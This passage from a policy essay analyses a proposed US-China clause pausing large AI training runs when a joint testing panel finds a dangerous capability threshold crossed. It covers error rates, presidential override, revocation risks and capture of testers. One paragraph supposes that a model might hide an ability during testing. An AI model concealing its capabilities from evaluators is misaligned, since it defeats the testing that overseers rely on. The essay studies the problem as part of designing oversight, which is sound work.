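5. From the thirtieth day, either leader may end the pause for both countries by publishing a signed finding that acknowledges the panel's result and gives the reason for going ahead.

If the panel wrongly says that an American model has crossed the threshold, the mistake should delay larger training runs by no more than about 30 days, because the president can end the pause then if the retest does not. With the error rates used earlier, at least two of the three tests will wrongly show a crossing about 3 percent of the time. If the panel tests one model from each country four times a year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 20 percent.

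The five Chinese testers could also declare a crossing on their own, perhaps to delay an American company about to start a large run. China would have to pause too, but it would lose less if it had no such run planned. For this reason, the president must acknowledge the panel's result in the finding but need not agree with it. China also has reason to dislike the clause, because letting each country train only up to its own previous maximum preserves the American lead.

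The same three tests miss about 10 percent of dangerous models. Testing again three months later would reduce that to about 1 percent if the errors were independent, but a model that hides an ability once will probably hide it again. Rule 2 therefore also covers a model that fails the tests while its developer uses it to do the research. Neither rule catches a secret model that foreign intelligence hasn't found. Three months is also a long time between tests when horizons double every four months.

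Suppose a president who wants to ignore the trigger fills the five American seats with loyalists. The Chinese testers can still report a crossing, which is the main reason for letting five votes decide. Refusing to hand over the model also counts as a crossing, much as Britain, France and the United States treated Japan's silence in 1938. The president can still wait 30 days and sign the finding, or send negotiators to the meeting with orders to reject everything. The clause therefore secures at most a month of restraint and a public refusal. If he won't observe even that month, China can resume its own training and will have little doubt that the United States broke the agreement.

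### If the people in charge want to undo it

Presidents can undo domestic rules, as Trump did with Biden's AI order. The June 2026 order is equally easy to revoke. A statute lasts longer, but a president can decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The president could allow one 90-day extension if he certified that a sale was under way. Trump did not certify this, but he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeated the instruction several times.

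The law still had some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores for almost a month, until the Justice Department assured them that they wouldn't face penalties. A law backing an AI trigger could make more use of companies' caution about legal risk, for example by letting people harmed by an illegal model sue its developer. The developer's lawyers and insurers would then have a reason to insist on the pause even if the president didn't.

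The objection that China's system offers few independent checks is harder to answer. Chinese courts can't overrule Xi, and a vote in the National People's Congress would add little because the Congress doesn't defy the party's leaders. The sample clause uses a signed finding partly because one works roughly the same way in both countries. The checks on China would have to come from outside: the American testers on the panel, American intelligence, and the prospect that the United States would resume training. If those seem too weak, the remaining options are physical, such as the mutual shutdown switches. Neither government is likely to accept these soon, because a switch meant to stop cheating could also be used in a war.

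A third worry is that somebody could capture the expert body. This has arguably begun at CAISI. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order. Fixed terms and a legal duty to publish would help, but perhaps not much, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of independent commissions while they challenged their removal in court.

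Companies could capture the testers too, because most people who can test an advanced model have worked for one of a few laboratories or might like to. Better pay would reduce this risk, as would barring testers from joining a laboratory for a year after they leave. The joint panel protects somewhat against both kinds of capture, because a White House or an American company that won over the American testers would still face the five testers Beijing chose, but it wouldn't help if both governments would rather not find anything.
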